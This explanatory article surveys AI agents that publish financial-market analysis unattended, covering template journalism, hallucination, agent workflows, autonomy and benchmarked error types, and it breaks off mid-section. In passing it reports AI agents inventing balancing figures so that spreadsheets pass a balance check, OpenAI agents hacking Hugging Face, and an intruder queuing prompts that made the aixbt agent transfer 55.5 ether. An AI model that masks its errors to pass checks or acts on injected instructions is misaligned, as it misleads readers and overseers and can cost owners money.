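# AI agents that publish financial-market analysis without human editors, and how far their output can be relied on

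## Background: how machines came to write about markets

Market analysis describes what the price of a share, bond, currency or commodity has done, offers reasons for the movement, and often suggests what may come next. Software has written some of it since at least 2014, at first by filling numbers into templates and later using language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some AI agents now do the whole job. An agent is a program built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools such as data feeds and code, and acts on the results. The person or company that sets up and runs an agent is its operator. An agent on a timer can pick a subject, fetch the figures, analyse them and publish a report every hour without anyone reading it first. How far readers can rely on automated analysis depends a good deal on whether a template or a language model produced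 it, because the two go wrong in different ways.

### What the analysis contains and who reads it

The simplest example is the note on a company's quarterly results. The Associated Press' *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) reports in a few sentences that Netflix made a profit of $3.4 billion, or 80 cents per share, compared with an average forecast of 79 cents from 12 analysts. Revenue was $12.56 billion, just short of the $12.57 billion that analysts expected, and the company forecast $12.86 billion for the following quarter. The item combines figures from the company's announcement, a ratio (profit divided by the number of shares) and forecasts from both analysts and the company.

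A fuller report would add the share price's history, more ratios, perhaps a statistical test of some pattern, and an explanation of why the price moved. The explanation is the hardest part to establish, because a price record doesn't include traders' reasons for trading.

Much of the audience is amateur. The FINRA Foundation's *What Matters to Consumers When Assessing Information for Financial Decision-Making?* (2025) found that 45% of US consumers surveyed said they used websites for information about managing money, 24% social media and 4% AI chatbots. YouGov's *DIY investing* (2026) found that 30% of American investors without a financial adviser turn to financial news sites and 22% to YouTube, while only 19% use companies' own earnings reports or investor materials. Most of these investors therefore do not routinely see the document that would expose a wrong figure. Programs also read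 the news. LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent company, sells a machine-readable feed of headlines to hedge funds that trade on them.

### P-values and backtests

If a share rose on 15 of the last 20 Fridays, the pattern could be due to luck, and a statistical test measures how easily luck could have produced it. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 rises and falls, and 21,700 of them contain at least 15 rises. If rises and falls are equally likely and each Friday is independent of the others, the chance of at least 15 rises is therefore about 2.1%. This figure is a p-value. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, defines a p-value informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than the value observed.

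The p-value depends on the specified statistical model. If shares of this kind rise on 55% of all days, the same 15 Fridays give a p-value of about 5.5%. Analysts conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below a threshold, usually 5%, so the Friday pattern is significant under the earlier assumption but not under this one.

As the statistician Stark (2016) put it, a small p-value means that either the explanation under test is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened. The p-value does not show which. A p-value of 2.1% therefore does not mean the Friday effect is 97.9% certain, and the association's list of principles, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), explicitly rules out that reading. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. Fifteen rises of 0.01% give the same result in this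 test as fifteen rises of 3%.

A more practical test is a backtest, which estimates what a trading rule would have earned in the past. For the Friday pattern, the rule might be to buy at Thursday's close and sell at Friday's. A program applies the rule to, say, ten years of prices and adds up the gains and losses. Nobody made those trades, so the total depends on the trading costs built into the program and on whether the rule used only information an investor could have had at the time of each trade.

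### Templates: the Associated Press from 2014

In mid-2014 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories other outlets republish, announced that software would take over most of its stories on US company earnings. According to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, AP staff had been writing about 300 of these a quarter, and the agency expected the number to rise to as many as 4,400. Simmons (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, says AP covered closer to 400 companies before the change and more than 4,000 after it.

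When a company announced its results, the data company Zacks Investment Research entered the figures. Software from a second firm, Automated Insights, read them and published a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds, using a template that AP journalists had helped to design. A template is a set of sentences with gaps, plus rules for choosing between phrases. For example, results "topped" expectations if profit per share exceeded the forecast and "missed" if it fell short. The design has lasted, as shown by an AP story from November 2016 about the snack maker Inventure Foods, which Simmons reprints. Apart from the numbers and the choice of verbs, it is close to the Netflix item of 2026.

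Human editors left this process well before language models arrived in newsrooms. When the first stories appeared in July 2014, people were still checking every one, the agency's managing editor told Poynter in *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. The agency planned to switch to spot checks once the faults were fixed, according to Colford's announcement. By the next update, White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, the system was producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter. The editor in charge of the rollout said in that update that there were far fewer errors than when reporters wrote the stories, and that almost all of them now came from someone entering a wrong number at the start.

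What made this possible was the modesty of the task. The stories contained no interpretation at all: in University of Washington Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*, the accounting researcher Ed deHaan describes an algorithm that "draws data from a pipe and wraps some words around it". (He and two colleagues later linked the stories to heavier trading in the companies' shares.)

The best-known failure was an AP story about Netflix. In July 2015 the company split its stock seven for one, replacing each share with seven new ones, each worth a seventh as much. The story said the shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when they had in fact more than doubled, as Business Insider's *Humans* pointed out. The story had not adjusted for the split. A fall of 71% to the new price of about $98 implies a starting price of about $338, which is the price of an old share. Dividing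 that by seven gives about $48, so the shares had gained roughly 100%.

The same story reported earnings of 6 cents a share as a miss against a forecast of 32 cents, which also dated from before the split. The Los Angeles Times and CNBC both carried the story before the correction, according to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*. AP had not yet found the cause when Splinter asked, though figures not adjusted for the split would explain both mistakes.

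### Language models, with an editor

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To write, the program calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes the answers more useful, and the resulting model can summarise a central bank's statement or compare two balance sheets without anyone drafting the sentences beforehand. A probable sentence can still be false, and researchers call a plausible falsehood produced by a model a hallucination.

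*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a leading open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. *AI Analyst* (2025), which evaluated models that wrote market reports from price data, found similar errors. Some reports cited a 200-day moving average (the mean price over the last 200 days) that was not in the data, and some mentioned months that the data did not cover.

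Fluent prose makes such problems harder to spot. In a pilot for *FinReportBench* (2026), three experts gave all 75 reports from three models the lowest score for readiness, although the writing was generally fluent. The experts objected to sourcing, missing components and presentation. These complaints don't establish that the reports were false, but they do show that fluent writing is weak evidence of a report's quality.

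News organisations mostly have an editor check the model's output before publication. Reuters, which publishes around 100,000 business news alerts a month, built a tool called Fact Genie that scans a press release in under five seconds and suggests alerts. *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025) reports that journalists check the suggestions and decide whether to publish, and that the first alert often goes out within six seconds. In that time, a journalist can compare a headline with a line in the press release but can check little else.

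The model's share of the work has since grown. By March 2026 the tool was also producing some of the first "urgents", or brief early stories, according to Reuters' editor-in-chief, quoted by Roush (2026). Another Reuters product uses AI to summarise company earnings and has extended coverage to more than 3,600 additional companies, according to Ramachandran's *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*. AP's expansion a decade earlier was similar in scale, but at Reuters journalists and editors oversee every item before it appears, according to LSEG's *Reuters Super Summaries*. The business magazine Fortune similarly says that AI helps with an initial draft, which senior editors then verify.

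The Netflix story shows why an editor's job is harder with a model than with a template. A template that ignores share splits will do so for every company that splits its shares, in the same sentence each time. An editor can trace one embarrassing story to the faulty rule, and fixing that rule prevents the same error in all later stories. Spot checks work well for templates because a sample of their output is a fair guide to the rest.

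A language model can handle a stock split correctly one day and get it wrong the next. A researcher at Reuters' parent company said, in a public conversation that Gupta reproduces, that the same model may give the same response twice or a different one, so his team monitors accuracy daily. Checking fifty of a model's reports gives an estimate of how often it makes mistakes, but does not find the mistakes in the fifty-first, and correcting one report does not make the next more accurate.

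The contrast is not absolute, because models also tend to repeat certain patterns. The stray 200-day average in *AI Analyst* is probably an example, since that indicator is so common in long-term market commentary. A fault in the instructions or the data can also recur in every report, so an operator may face both kinds of failure at once.

### Agents and their working cycle

An agent combines a language model with other software. CFA Institute's *Agentic AI For Finance*, a guide from the professional body for investment analysts, lists the added parts as instructions, tools, information retrieval, memory, and guardrails, which are rules and filters that block unwanted inputs or actions. It also distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps, for instance fetching a fund's returns, calculating what drove them, writing the commentary and exporting a PDF.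 In an agent, the model chooses the next step. It outputs the name of a tool and the inputs, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Many working systems combine agents and workflows.

A cycle begins with a trigger, usually a scheduled time. *Automating Financial Intelligence*, by the software developer Cufaro (2025), describes a system that reviews a share portfolio every Friday at 10 p.m. UTC. Commercial services now include a timer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lets customers schedule a saved prompt to run unattended on its servers, at most once an hour.

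Next the agent collects data. Cufaro's scripts fetch prices, news sentiment and account figures from a broker and store them in a database that the agents can query. A briefing system for financial analysts, which the technical publisher O'Reilly presents step by step, needs more steps because it draws on the open web. One agent divides the question into sections, a second searches a list of preferred sources and widens the search if they yield too little, and a third discards broken links, wrong dates, duplicate stories and pages behind a paywall. These filters remove bad sources but do not establish that the remaining ones support the claims later based on them.

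A well-built agent then uses code to calculate ratios, p-values or backtest results, because language models are unreliable at arithmetic. The model may still have specified the wrong calculation, even though the code will carry it out correctly.

The model starts drafting once it has the numbers. Cufaro uses one agent to argue for holding the shares and another to argue against. Each criticises the other's case, and then a "manager" agent writes the final report. According to his post, which he had an AI write, this procedure significantly reduces hallucinations, but the post includes no measurements.

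These systems often check a draft by having one model criticise it and another revise it, repeating until the text passes or reaches a set limit on rounds. *MaRGen* (2025), a system for business market research rather than securities, includes such a reviewer and still produces a six-page report in about seven minutes for roughly $1. A price that low hardly limits how much an operator can publish.

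The last step is publication. Cufaro's report goes only to his own inbox, but publishing it would take little more work. In March 2026 the blogging service WordPress.com began to let agents draft and publish posts, with human approval at every step (The Next Web, 2026). *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a database of AI projects lists about 30 news outlets built around AI, and that at least one of them publishes without human approval.

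In Anthropic's scheduled runs, a second model normally allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's consent. The service labels each finished run as succeeded, failed or cancelled, but the company's documentation warns that these labels describe how the session ended, not whether the agent did the work. A blocked request for data appears only in the full transcript, so an operator who reads only the list of runs could miss that the agent had been unable to reach a price feed for a week.

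## What it means for an agent to initiate, run and publish an analysis

A published report is fully autonomous if the agent chose its question, carried out the analysis and released the result. Judging each report by these three steps is clearer than calling the agent itself "autonomous", which tends to hide the operator's decisions. Even an operator who never reads a transcript has decided things such as which price feed the agent can reach and how often it runs.

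Suppose a retailer's shares fall 8% in a morning and an agent publishes a report blaming weak sales. The agent initiates the analysis by picking that retailer and that morning over everything else that moved. Running the analysis includes choosing what to compare the fall with, over what period, and which explanation to prefer. Publishing it means releasing the report to readers. A person could take over any one of these decisions and leave the others to the agent, for instance by naming the retailer, prescribing the comparison, or holding the draft until someone has read it.

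An agent can initiate, run and publish an analysis on its own even if its operator can switch it off, and the operator may first see the report when readers do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", acting on perception and learning instead of strictly following fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", which an agent lacks if an administrator can shut down its servers.

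### Continuous publication

An agent's stream is all the reports it publishes over time. A stream is continuous when the agent keeps producing reports on a timer or in response to events, and no finished report has to wait for a person.

The pace of publication determines how much work a reviewer would face. An hourly agent publishes 24 reports a day. At 20 minutes each, one person could review them all by working eight hours a day, seven days a week. At one report a minute, the same care would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts. A fast pace can therefore make review impractical, but even a daily report may have no reviewer, so pace matters less than whether each report has to wait for a person to review it.

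Software can also reject a report without anyone reading it, by applying a minimum score for publication. At Moj Kraj, a Croatian local-news site, only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 daily drafts score high enough, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). AI drafted that article, and editors then worked on it.

### Drafting tools, trading agents and personal advice

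Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, distinguishes agents, which can do parts of a journalist's job on their own, from writing assistants, which help the journalist work faster. Its example is the publisher Mediahuis, which is testing a chain of agents for routine news. One may scan feeds from parliament, another drafts the story, and others check the facts and the legal risks. No reporter works on these stories, and the system falls short of autonomous publication only because a human editor reviews the output and makes the final decision.

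*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) illustrates the difference between research tools and trading agents with two products from the American broker Robinhood. The earlier product, Cortex, does research, while the newer Agentic Trading accounts let an agent see account data and place orders within the account's permissions. In July 2026 Robinhood reported that customers had opened nearly 100,000 of these accounts, holding more than $100 million. Even if a read-only agent and one with trading permission make the same forecast, only the second can place an order and immediately expose its owner to losses. An agent that publishes its analysis doesn't place orders either, but readers may trade on what it publishes.

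A published report is the same for every reader, whether or not they asked for it, while personal advice responds to one person's question about their own money. *Coinvisor* (2025) describes a chatbot that gives cryptocurrency investors personal advice. Its designers deliberately gave it no means of trading, because a model can misread a financial command and nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction.

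### Who decides what in practice

The division of labour varies between systems, and sometimes within one outlet:

| Output | Coverage | Who chooses the question | Who carries out the analysis | Who releases the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aixbt, hourly posts | Cryptocurrency markets | The agent, from sources its developers probably select | The agent | Probably the agent |
| aixbt, replies | Mostly cryptocurrency | The user who asks | The agent | The agent |
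| Chinese fund report | A gold fund | Apparently people, in advance | Four AI roles in a fixed order | People, after cross-checks |
| Redazione Zero | General news | Agents, under a charter | Agents | Software, unless an AI verifier objects |
| RuntimeWire, OpenAI story | Technology news | The founder | Agents | The founder |
| Tucson Daily Brief, routine items | Local news | Software, from news feeds | Software | Software |

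The agent aixbt comments on cryptocurrencies on X. Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical characteristics, and potential value accumulation path*, followed it for nearly a month. It posted about a token, project or topic at about ten minutes past each hour, and answered more than 2,000 users a day. It had gained over 300,000 followers in under three months.

aixbt has more freedom to choose its subjects than a template-based system, but that freedom has limits. Khemani infers that the developers supply the model with a directory of projects and a flow of social media posts, so they must at least specify which accounts and which areas of crypto it follows. He worries that a project could pay them for a favourable place in that material. aixbt could also choose a timely subject and get it wrong. When a token called MIRA went from nothing to a market value of $70 million within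 hours, the agent posted about it but completely misunderstood what the project did. An editor might have caught the mistake, or might have made it too, since so little information was available.

CFi.CN's *AI Agent实现研报全链条自动化 黄金ETF案例验证质量媲美真人* (2026) summarises a brokerage-style research note about a more cautious system from China, which has four AI roles: news collector, data engineer, writer and compliance reviewer. The roles run in a fixed sequence, and the writer fills a set framework with data, so the system is closer to a workflow than to an agent.

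The test case was a review of May 2026 for a gold exchange-traded fund, whose shares trade like a company's, with an outlook for June. According to the note, readers in a blind test found it hard to tell the AI's version from a human one. Similar structure and style don't show that the figures are right, and people should still cross-check the work and vet the outlook, according to the note.

Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, leaves much more to software. Each morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, independently gather news, and automated checks filter it. The system then selects and writes the stories, separate AI verifiers can block them, and a final agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. Kahn reports that the publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not select, review or approve stories beforehand. The site's charter bans crime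 and court reporting, medical advice, and information about doses. Salmeri has in effect made part of the first decision in advance by ruling out subjects where a mistake could do serious harm.

Salmeri also decides whether to correct or withdraw a published article when a reader challenges it. Readers can get a response within 48 hours. The system, as he put it, "does not rule on its own conduct". By October 2026 the site had published four corrections, one of them involving a misinterpreted fact-check, according to Abu-Fadel. This count is hard to interpret because it depends on how many articles the site had published and how hard anyone had looked for mistakes.

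RuntimeWire, an American technology site that Ryan Merket founded in May 2026, is best known for a scoop. At the Black Hat security conference that August, OpenAI disclosed details of how its agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. RuntimeWire had nobody there but published more than three hours before Wired, as Wired's reporter acknowledged in a passage quoted in Roush's *When an AI news site breaks a story* (2026). Daily Baltic's *AI news outlet beat human journalists to hacking story* (2026) describes a system that continuously searches for signs of new events, which gives the impression that the software found the story.

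Merket's account is different. He told Kahn that he spotted the disclosure in a live transcript, judged it newsworthy and fed the transcript to his agents. They compared it with official materials and existing records of the incident, and the first version appeared about six minutes later. Because a person chose the question, the scoop is a poor example of an agent initiating an analysis, but it does show how fast agents can work after that choice. Other articles on the site fit the definition better. Forward Future's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* reports that RuntimeWire has published nearly 2,000 articles since May, many with no human intervention. The system costs roughly $100 a day to run, not counting the labour of Merket, who says he works 14 to 16 hours a day.

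Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine items from RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of a site's new stories), but a person reviews anything with higher stakes. The founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every town hall story and estimates that the AI's drafts are about 90% ready. A market publisher could similarly automate a calendar of results dates but have a person review an allegation of accounting fraud. Review does not require a large staff. At the Montreal outlet Journal Métro, the editor-in-chief is the only human hire and verifies every draft.

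### What an outsider can verify

Most of these accounts come from the operators, and Abu-Fadel notes that nobody audited the outlets' accuracy for the original feature. Readers can see the text and when it was published, but they usually can't tell whether anyone read it before publication.

Crypto trading ought to be an easier case, because a blockchain publicly records every transaction. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) used these records to study investment agents in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. (Their affiliations include IC3, an academic initiative on cryptocurrencies, and the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital.) From 1,900 projects labelled as AI, they identified 1,035 trading or investment agents and picked ten for closer study, favouring large ones and a range of types. Only three actively traded pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies, and the other five, including aixbt, offered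 advice or simulated trades.

Yu and colleagues conclude that many of the ten gave no clear evidence of autonomous trading, but the paper acknowledges that ten hand-picked projects can't represent more than a thousand. A service that only gives advice may also still be autonomous in giving it. Their finding about the four projects with public wallet addresses is more informative. Even for these, they couldn't establish whether software had started a transaction or a person had signed it by hand, because the ledger records what an account did but not who or what initiated it.

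When interviewed, the team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which more than 17,000 agents had launched by September 2025, said that most were basic connections to other services and that few could carry out advanced transactions on their own. The team can see inside the systems, but its statement is one team's informed opinion rather than a count.

Published commentary leaves less evidence than trading does of whether an agent acted alone. Aixbt's replies are unusual in offering several clues. The agent posted two thousand a day, or one every 43 seconds around the clock, and a public log showed it creating, evaluating and posting each reply in real time. Khemani put the chance that the replies were completely autonomous at 99%. When he asked the agent about football, it described Manchester City as competing with Liverpool for the league title, which had been true a year earlier. Models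 with old training data often make that kind of mistake, so it is evidence that a model wrote the reply, but only the pace and the log bear on whether a person approved it.

The hourly posts had no such log. One person could write 24 short posts a day and schedule them in advance, and Khemani did not rule out that people had done this.

A breach in March 2025 exposed some of the controls behind the account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records an allegation that someone got into aixbt's dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then reportedly sent the intruder 55.5 ether (cryptocurrency worth about $106,200). The developer who oversees the account, known as 0rxbt, said the intruder had broken into the dashboard and had not manipulated the agent. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* reported this explanation but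 called the bot "supposedly autonomous" and said the episode might be a scam.

An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* attributes the transfer to "malicious prompts" after unauthorised access to the dashboard. Breaking into the dashboard gives an intruder the operator's controls, so it differs from tricking the model through public messages, which exploits a weakness in the model. If 0rxbt's account is right, anyone with access to the dashboard could queue an instruction and the agent would act on it under its own name. Readers of the feed would have had no obvious way to tell whether a person had queued an action or the agent had initiated it.

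Operators' descriptions of their own systems are also hard to interpret. Alpha Análisis' *Why I Created an Autonomous Finance Blog Powered by AI* calls the site, which offers daily analysis of Bitcoin and other assets, "100% automated" and says its creator's only job is to build and improve the system. It also describes the content as "supervised and improved daily". Both could be true if the supervision happens after publication. Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* reports that RuntimeWire maintains its process ends with people, which is hard to reconcile with many articles appearing without any intervention.

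Commercial interests can affect whether a description emphasizes an agent's autonomy or the people behind it. The crypto token associated with Aixbt had a market value above $400 million in January 2025, and a reputation as a tireless machine analyst probably helped the token. A news site that wants readers' trust has more reason to emphasize the person in charge.

Better records would settle part of this. Yu and colleagues suggest signed records of each step, standard logs that link decisions to trades, and trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that can prove which program ran. Khemani proposed such an environment for aixbt's posts, ideally with public data sources. If a signed log covered the whole process and showed that a program finished a long report two seconds before posting it, no one could have read it in between. A ten-minute gap would prove much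 less, since someone might have read the report carefully or it might have just waited in a queue. The log would also need to cover the inputs to reveal that a developer had added a favoured token to the source list that morning.

### An editor who never vetoes, and a fixed list of questions

When an editor can stop any report but has never stopped one, who releases the reports depends on what happens if the editor does nothing. If each report waits for approval, a person releases it, however carelessly. If it goes out after ten minutes unless the editor objects, the agent releases it, and reports keep going out even while the editor is asleep.

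An editor who must approve every report may click without reading it. Suppose each report independently has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would lead a careful editor to stop it. An hourly agent publishes 504 reports in three weeks, and the chance that none of them has such a fault is 0.98^504, or about 1 in 26,000. If the editor vetoes nothing in those three weeks, either faults are much rarer than assumed or the editor is missing them. A person still formally decides what to release, but without other evidence that the editor reads the drafts, such as edits to them, readers have little reason to trust these reports more than unreviewed ones.

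An agent that works through a fixed list of questions in order does not choose its subjects. Cufaro's system, which reviews the same portfolio every Friday, is similar, because anyone who knows the timetable can name the next subject. An agent that may pick from the list is making a choice, and even a short list can leave it many options. Fifty companies, with ten measures and four periods for each, allow 2,000 possible reports, of which an hourly agent publishes 24 a day.

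In that arrangement, the operator chooses the companies, but the agent chooses most of what determines the result. Redazione Zero's charter and aixbt's sources similarly limit the range of possible stories without determining which one the agent picks. If the operator could not name the exact question before the run begins, the agent is choosing at least part of it. An agent free to publish the most striking of 2,000 comparisons has many more chances to mistake luck for a pattern than one that must examine the same share every Friday.

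## Kinds of error in a market report, and how small error rates add up

Suppose an agent publishes this about a retailer: "Sales were $2.1 billion last quarter, down 6% on the year. The shares fell 8% this morning because of the weak sales. At nine times earnings they look cheap, and they should recover by spring." The passage makes at least five claims, meaning statements that someone can check or judge separately. Any of them can be wrong while the others are right, and each needs different evidence.

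| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | Sales were $2.1 billion last quarter | The filing gives another figure, or the figure belongs to another company, period or unit |
| Calculation | Sales were down 6% on the year | The inputs are wrong, or the arithmetic is |
| Definition | The shares cost nine times earnings | "Earnings" leaves out costs that the usual measure includes, or the ratio doesn't mean what the report takes it to mean |
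| Causal explanation | The shares fell because of the weak sales | They fell before the sales figures came out, or would have fallen anyway |
| Forecast | The shares should recover by spring | The evidence never supported the forecast, or forecasts made this way usually fail |

### Recorded facts

Current agents copy numbers out of filings accurately, and their mistakes are mostly about what a number refers to. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) put 540 questions about US company filings to agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Between 95% and 99% of the numbers in the answers had digits and arithmetic that agreed with the cited filing. The share that belonged to the company, quantity, period and unit the agent had given was 95% for the GPT agent, 94% for the Claude agent and 85% for the DeepSeek agent.

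The GPT agent was asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which appears in a filing but was the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. In another case, the Claude agent read a column of dollars as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as $0.54 million. The Associated Press story about Netflix's share split also misinterpreted real figures, since both of the prices it compared were genuine.

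A search of the filing for "256" will find the number, so the most obvious check doesn't catch the error. Zhu and colleagues found a correct number with the wrong meaning in 68% to 82% of the claims that failed any of their checks. Their definition also counts correct arithmetic that gives the wrong answer. Without those cases, the share is 54% to 72%.

Many of the questions test rules that filings do not state next to the number. For instance, large investment managers reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until the start of 2023, and have reported it in dollars since. An agent that missed the change would conclude that a steady holding had grown a thousandfold. All three agents did poorly on group totals like Point72's, with more than half of their numbers failing the test of meaning. But the agents had only a limited search tool, so some of these errors probably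 occurred because they never saw the relevant passages.

A number can also have no source. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), agents built complete spreadsheet models of companies, the kind bankers use to price a takeover. Graders scored ten of the tasks in detail. Human professionals averaged 77%, an agent using GPT-5.4 averaged 71%, and one using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 62%.

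The graders occasionally found unsupported or invented values among otherwise valid results. On a balance sheet, assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, and the agents often made the two sides match by inserting an implausible made-up figure. Checking that the sheet balances then no longer reveals the missing number. Krumdick and colleagues did not count the unsupported or invented values, so their frequency is unknown.

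### Calculations and definitions

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the prospects of the 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. The two researchers, who work for Spain's securities regulator, also catalogued the reasoning errors they saw.

Some errors were plain arithmetic, such as a weighted score of 0.71 instead of 0.56. Others came from the wrong inputs. One answer combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, and another used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, the Spanish travel-technology firm. In one case, a model gave every bank the same default score of 0.85. In another, a model acknowledged that it had a company's return on equity wrong but kept using the wrong figure. An agent that revises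 its own drafts may therefore acknowledge an error and still publish the wrong number.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk publish no error rates because, they say, rates depend heavily on the prompt and the model. Their examples show which errors can happen but not how often. They saw arithmetic and financial reasoning improve a good deal over the ten months, but errors in retrieval, calculation and interpretation still recurred in January 2026.

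A report can misinterpret a measure even when every number is right. In the Spanish study, models sometimes treated a low price-to-book ratio (share price divided by net assets per share) as a bad sign, while the study's scoring scheme treated it as a sign that the shares might be cheap. A low ratio can also mean that investors expect the assets to earn little, so a report needs to state which interpretation it uses and why.

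Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, offer the best available estimate of how these causes compare. They started from a public dataset of 357 agent runs on financial questions, produced by five models, in which 190 runs had ended in a wrong answer. Each failed run received one label for the earliest cause of the failure:

| Earliest cause | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
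| Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that don't compare, for example in unit or measure | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong, outdated or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 2 | 1.1% |

One question was about the performance of Walmart's domestic and international operations. The agent queried a table of total income before tax when it should have used income from continuing operations. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Rerunning the agent's calculation would give the same wrong answer, because the error was in the choice of data.

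In the subtler Caterpillar case, the agent was asked how significant the company's Resource Industries division was. It divided the division's revenue by the whole company's revenue and got 19.1%. The expected answer was 17.5%, which divides by the combined revenue of all the reportable divisions. The agent had retrieved both totals but used the wrong one.

The two percentages imply that the divisions' combined revenue is about 9% larger than the company's. This can happen because divisions can sell to one another, and a company removes those internal sales from its overall revenue. Dividing a division's revenue, including internal sales, by the company's overall revenue overstates the division's share. If a report stated which total it used as the denominator, readers could at least notice the error.

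Errors classed as arithmetic are rare, and some of them are errors of wording. For Citibank's pension expense, an agent correctly calculated that −27 + 21 = −6 but reported an *increase* of $6 million. In a different run, an agent correctly found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years but called this the *majority*.

The percentages are uncertain because a single call to a language model assigned each label and no person checked them. The categories also overlap. For example, the Walmart mistake could reasonably count as either the wrong evidence or the wrong measure, so the split between 76% and 17% is only approximate. The finding that few errors were arithmetic is more reliable, because the labelling model would have had to mislabel dozens of runs for arithmetic to be a major cause. It is also plausible, because the agents use code for their calculations.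 An operator who only reruns the calculations will therefore catch very few mistakes.

### Explanations and forecasts

A causal explanation can be wrong even when all the facts it cites are accurate. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a model looks for the news article that best explains a price move in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. A contract's price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event. When a contract on Ethereum reaching $6,000 by the end of 2026 fell from 0.320 to 0.225, the model scored an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat at 0.75 out of 1 as an explanation for the fall.

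The model often used the same article to explain moves in other Ethereum contracts, whether they had risen or fallen. The article can't explain either move if it fits both equally well. But a fact-checker would still find that the article is real, is about the right asset and contains nothing false.

The system sometimes did better. When the price of a contract on a Bank of Japan rate increase jumped from 0.690 to 0.844, the model picked an earlier article to explain the move. The article reported that the bank would weigh the pros and cons of raising rates. Its timing and direction fit the jump, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

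*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a sensible standard for such passages. Its model answers give an event, how it acts, its final effect and at least one counterbalancing point. A report on the retailer would therefore explain how the sales figure changed investors' expectations of profit, and then consider other explanations. If every other retailer's shares also fell 8% that morning, weak sales at this one are probably not the reason.

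A forecast can't be checked on the day it appears, and one outcome is weak evidence of its quality. Even if an agent is perfectly calibrated, about three of every ten shares it gives a 70% chance of rising will fall. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together and compare the result with people's scores.

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with outcomes for 25 large US companies, using reports from four AI research agents and from professional analysts. They measured each forecast's error as a percentage, on a scale that treats forecasts above and below the outcome alike. For company results such as revenue and profit, one firm's analysts had an overall error of 17.1%, and the agents ranged from 17.5% to 27.6%. The best agent was close to the analysts overall, but on revenue alone the analysts' error was 10.6% and the best agent's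 was 18.7%.

The agents did better at predicting the direction of share prices. Over six months, 62% to 77% of their buy and sell recommendations were correct, compared with 53% for the same firm. But the test covered few companies over a short period, and in a rising market anyone who mostly recommends buying will look skilled.

Other tests found weaker results. In the Spanish study, the models correctly predicted whether a share would beat the index over the next month 55% to 58% of the time on average, depending on the prompt. *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?* (Pan, Cui and Yang, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on outcomes that had not yet happened and found its accuracy indistinguishable from chance at every horizon. Gemini's outlook tended to follow the sentiment of its sources, which did not predict returns. These studies mostly used models from 2025,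 so newer agents may forecast better.

### Counting the errors in 1,440 memos

Most of these studies start from individual questions or from answers already known to be wrong, but a reader needs to know how many errors an ordinary, complete report contains. To measure this in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four systems each write a memo on each of 30 large companies for each of the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025, producing 360 memos per system and 1,440 in all.

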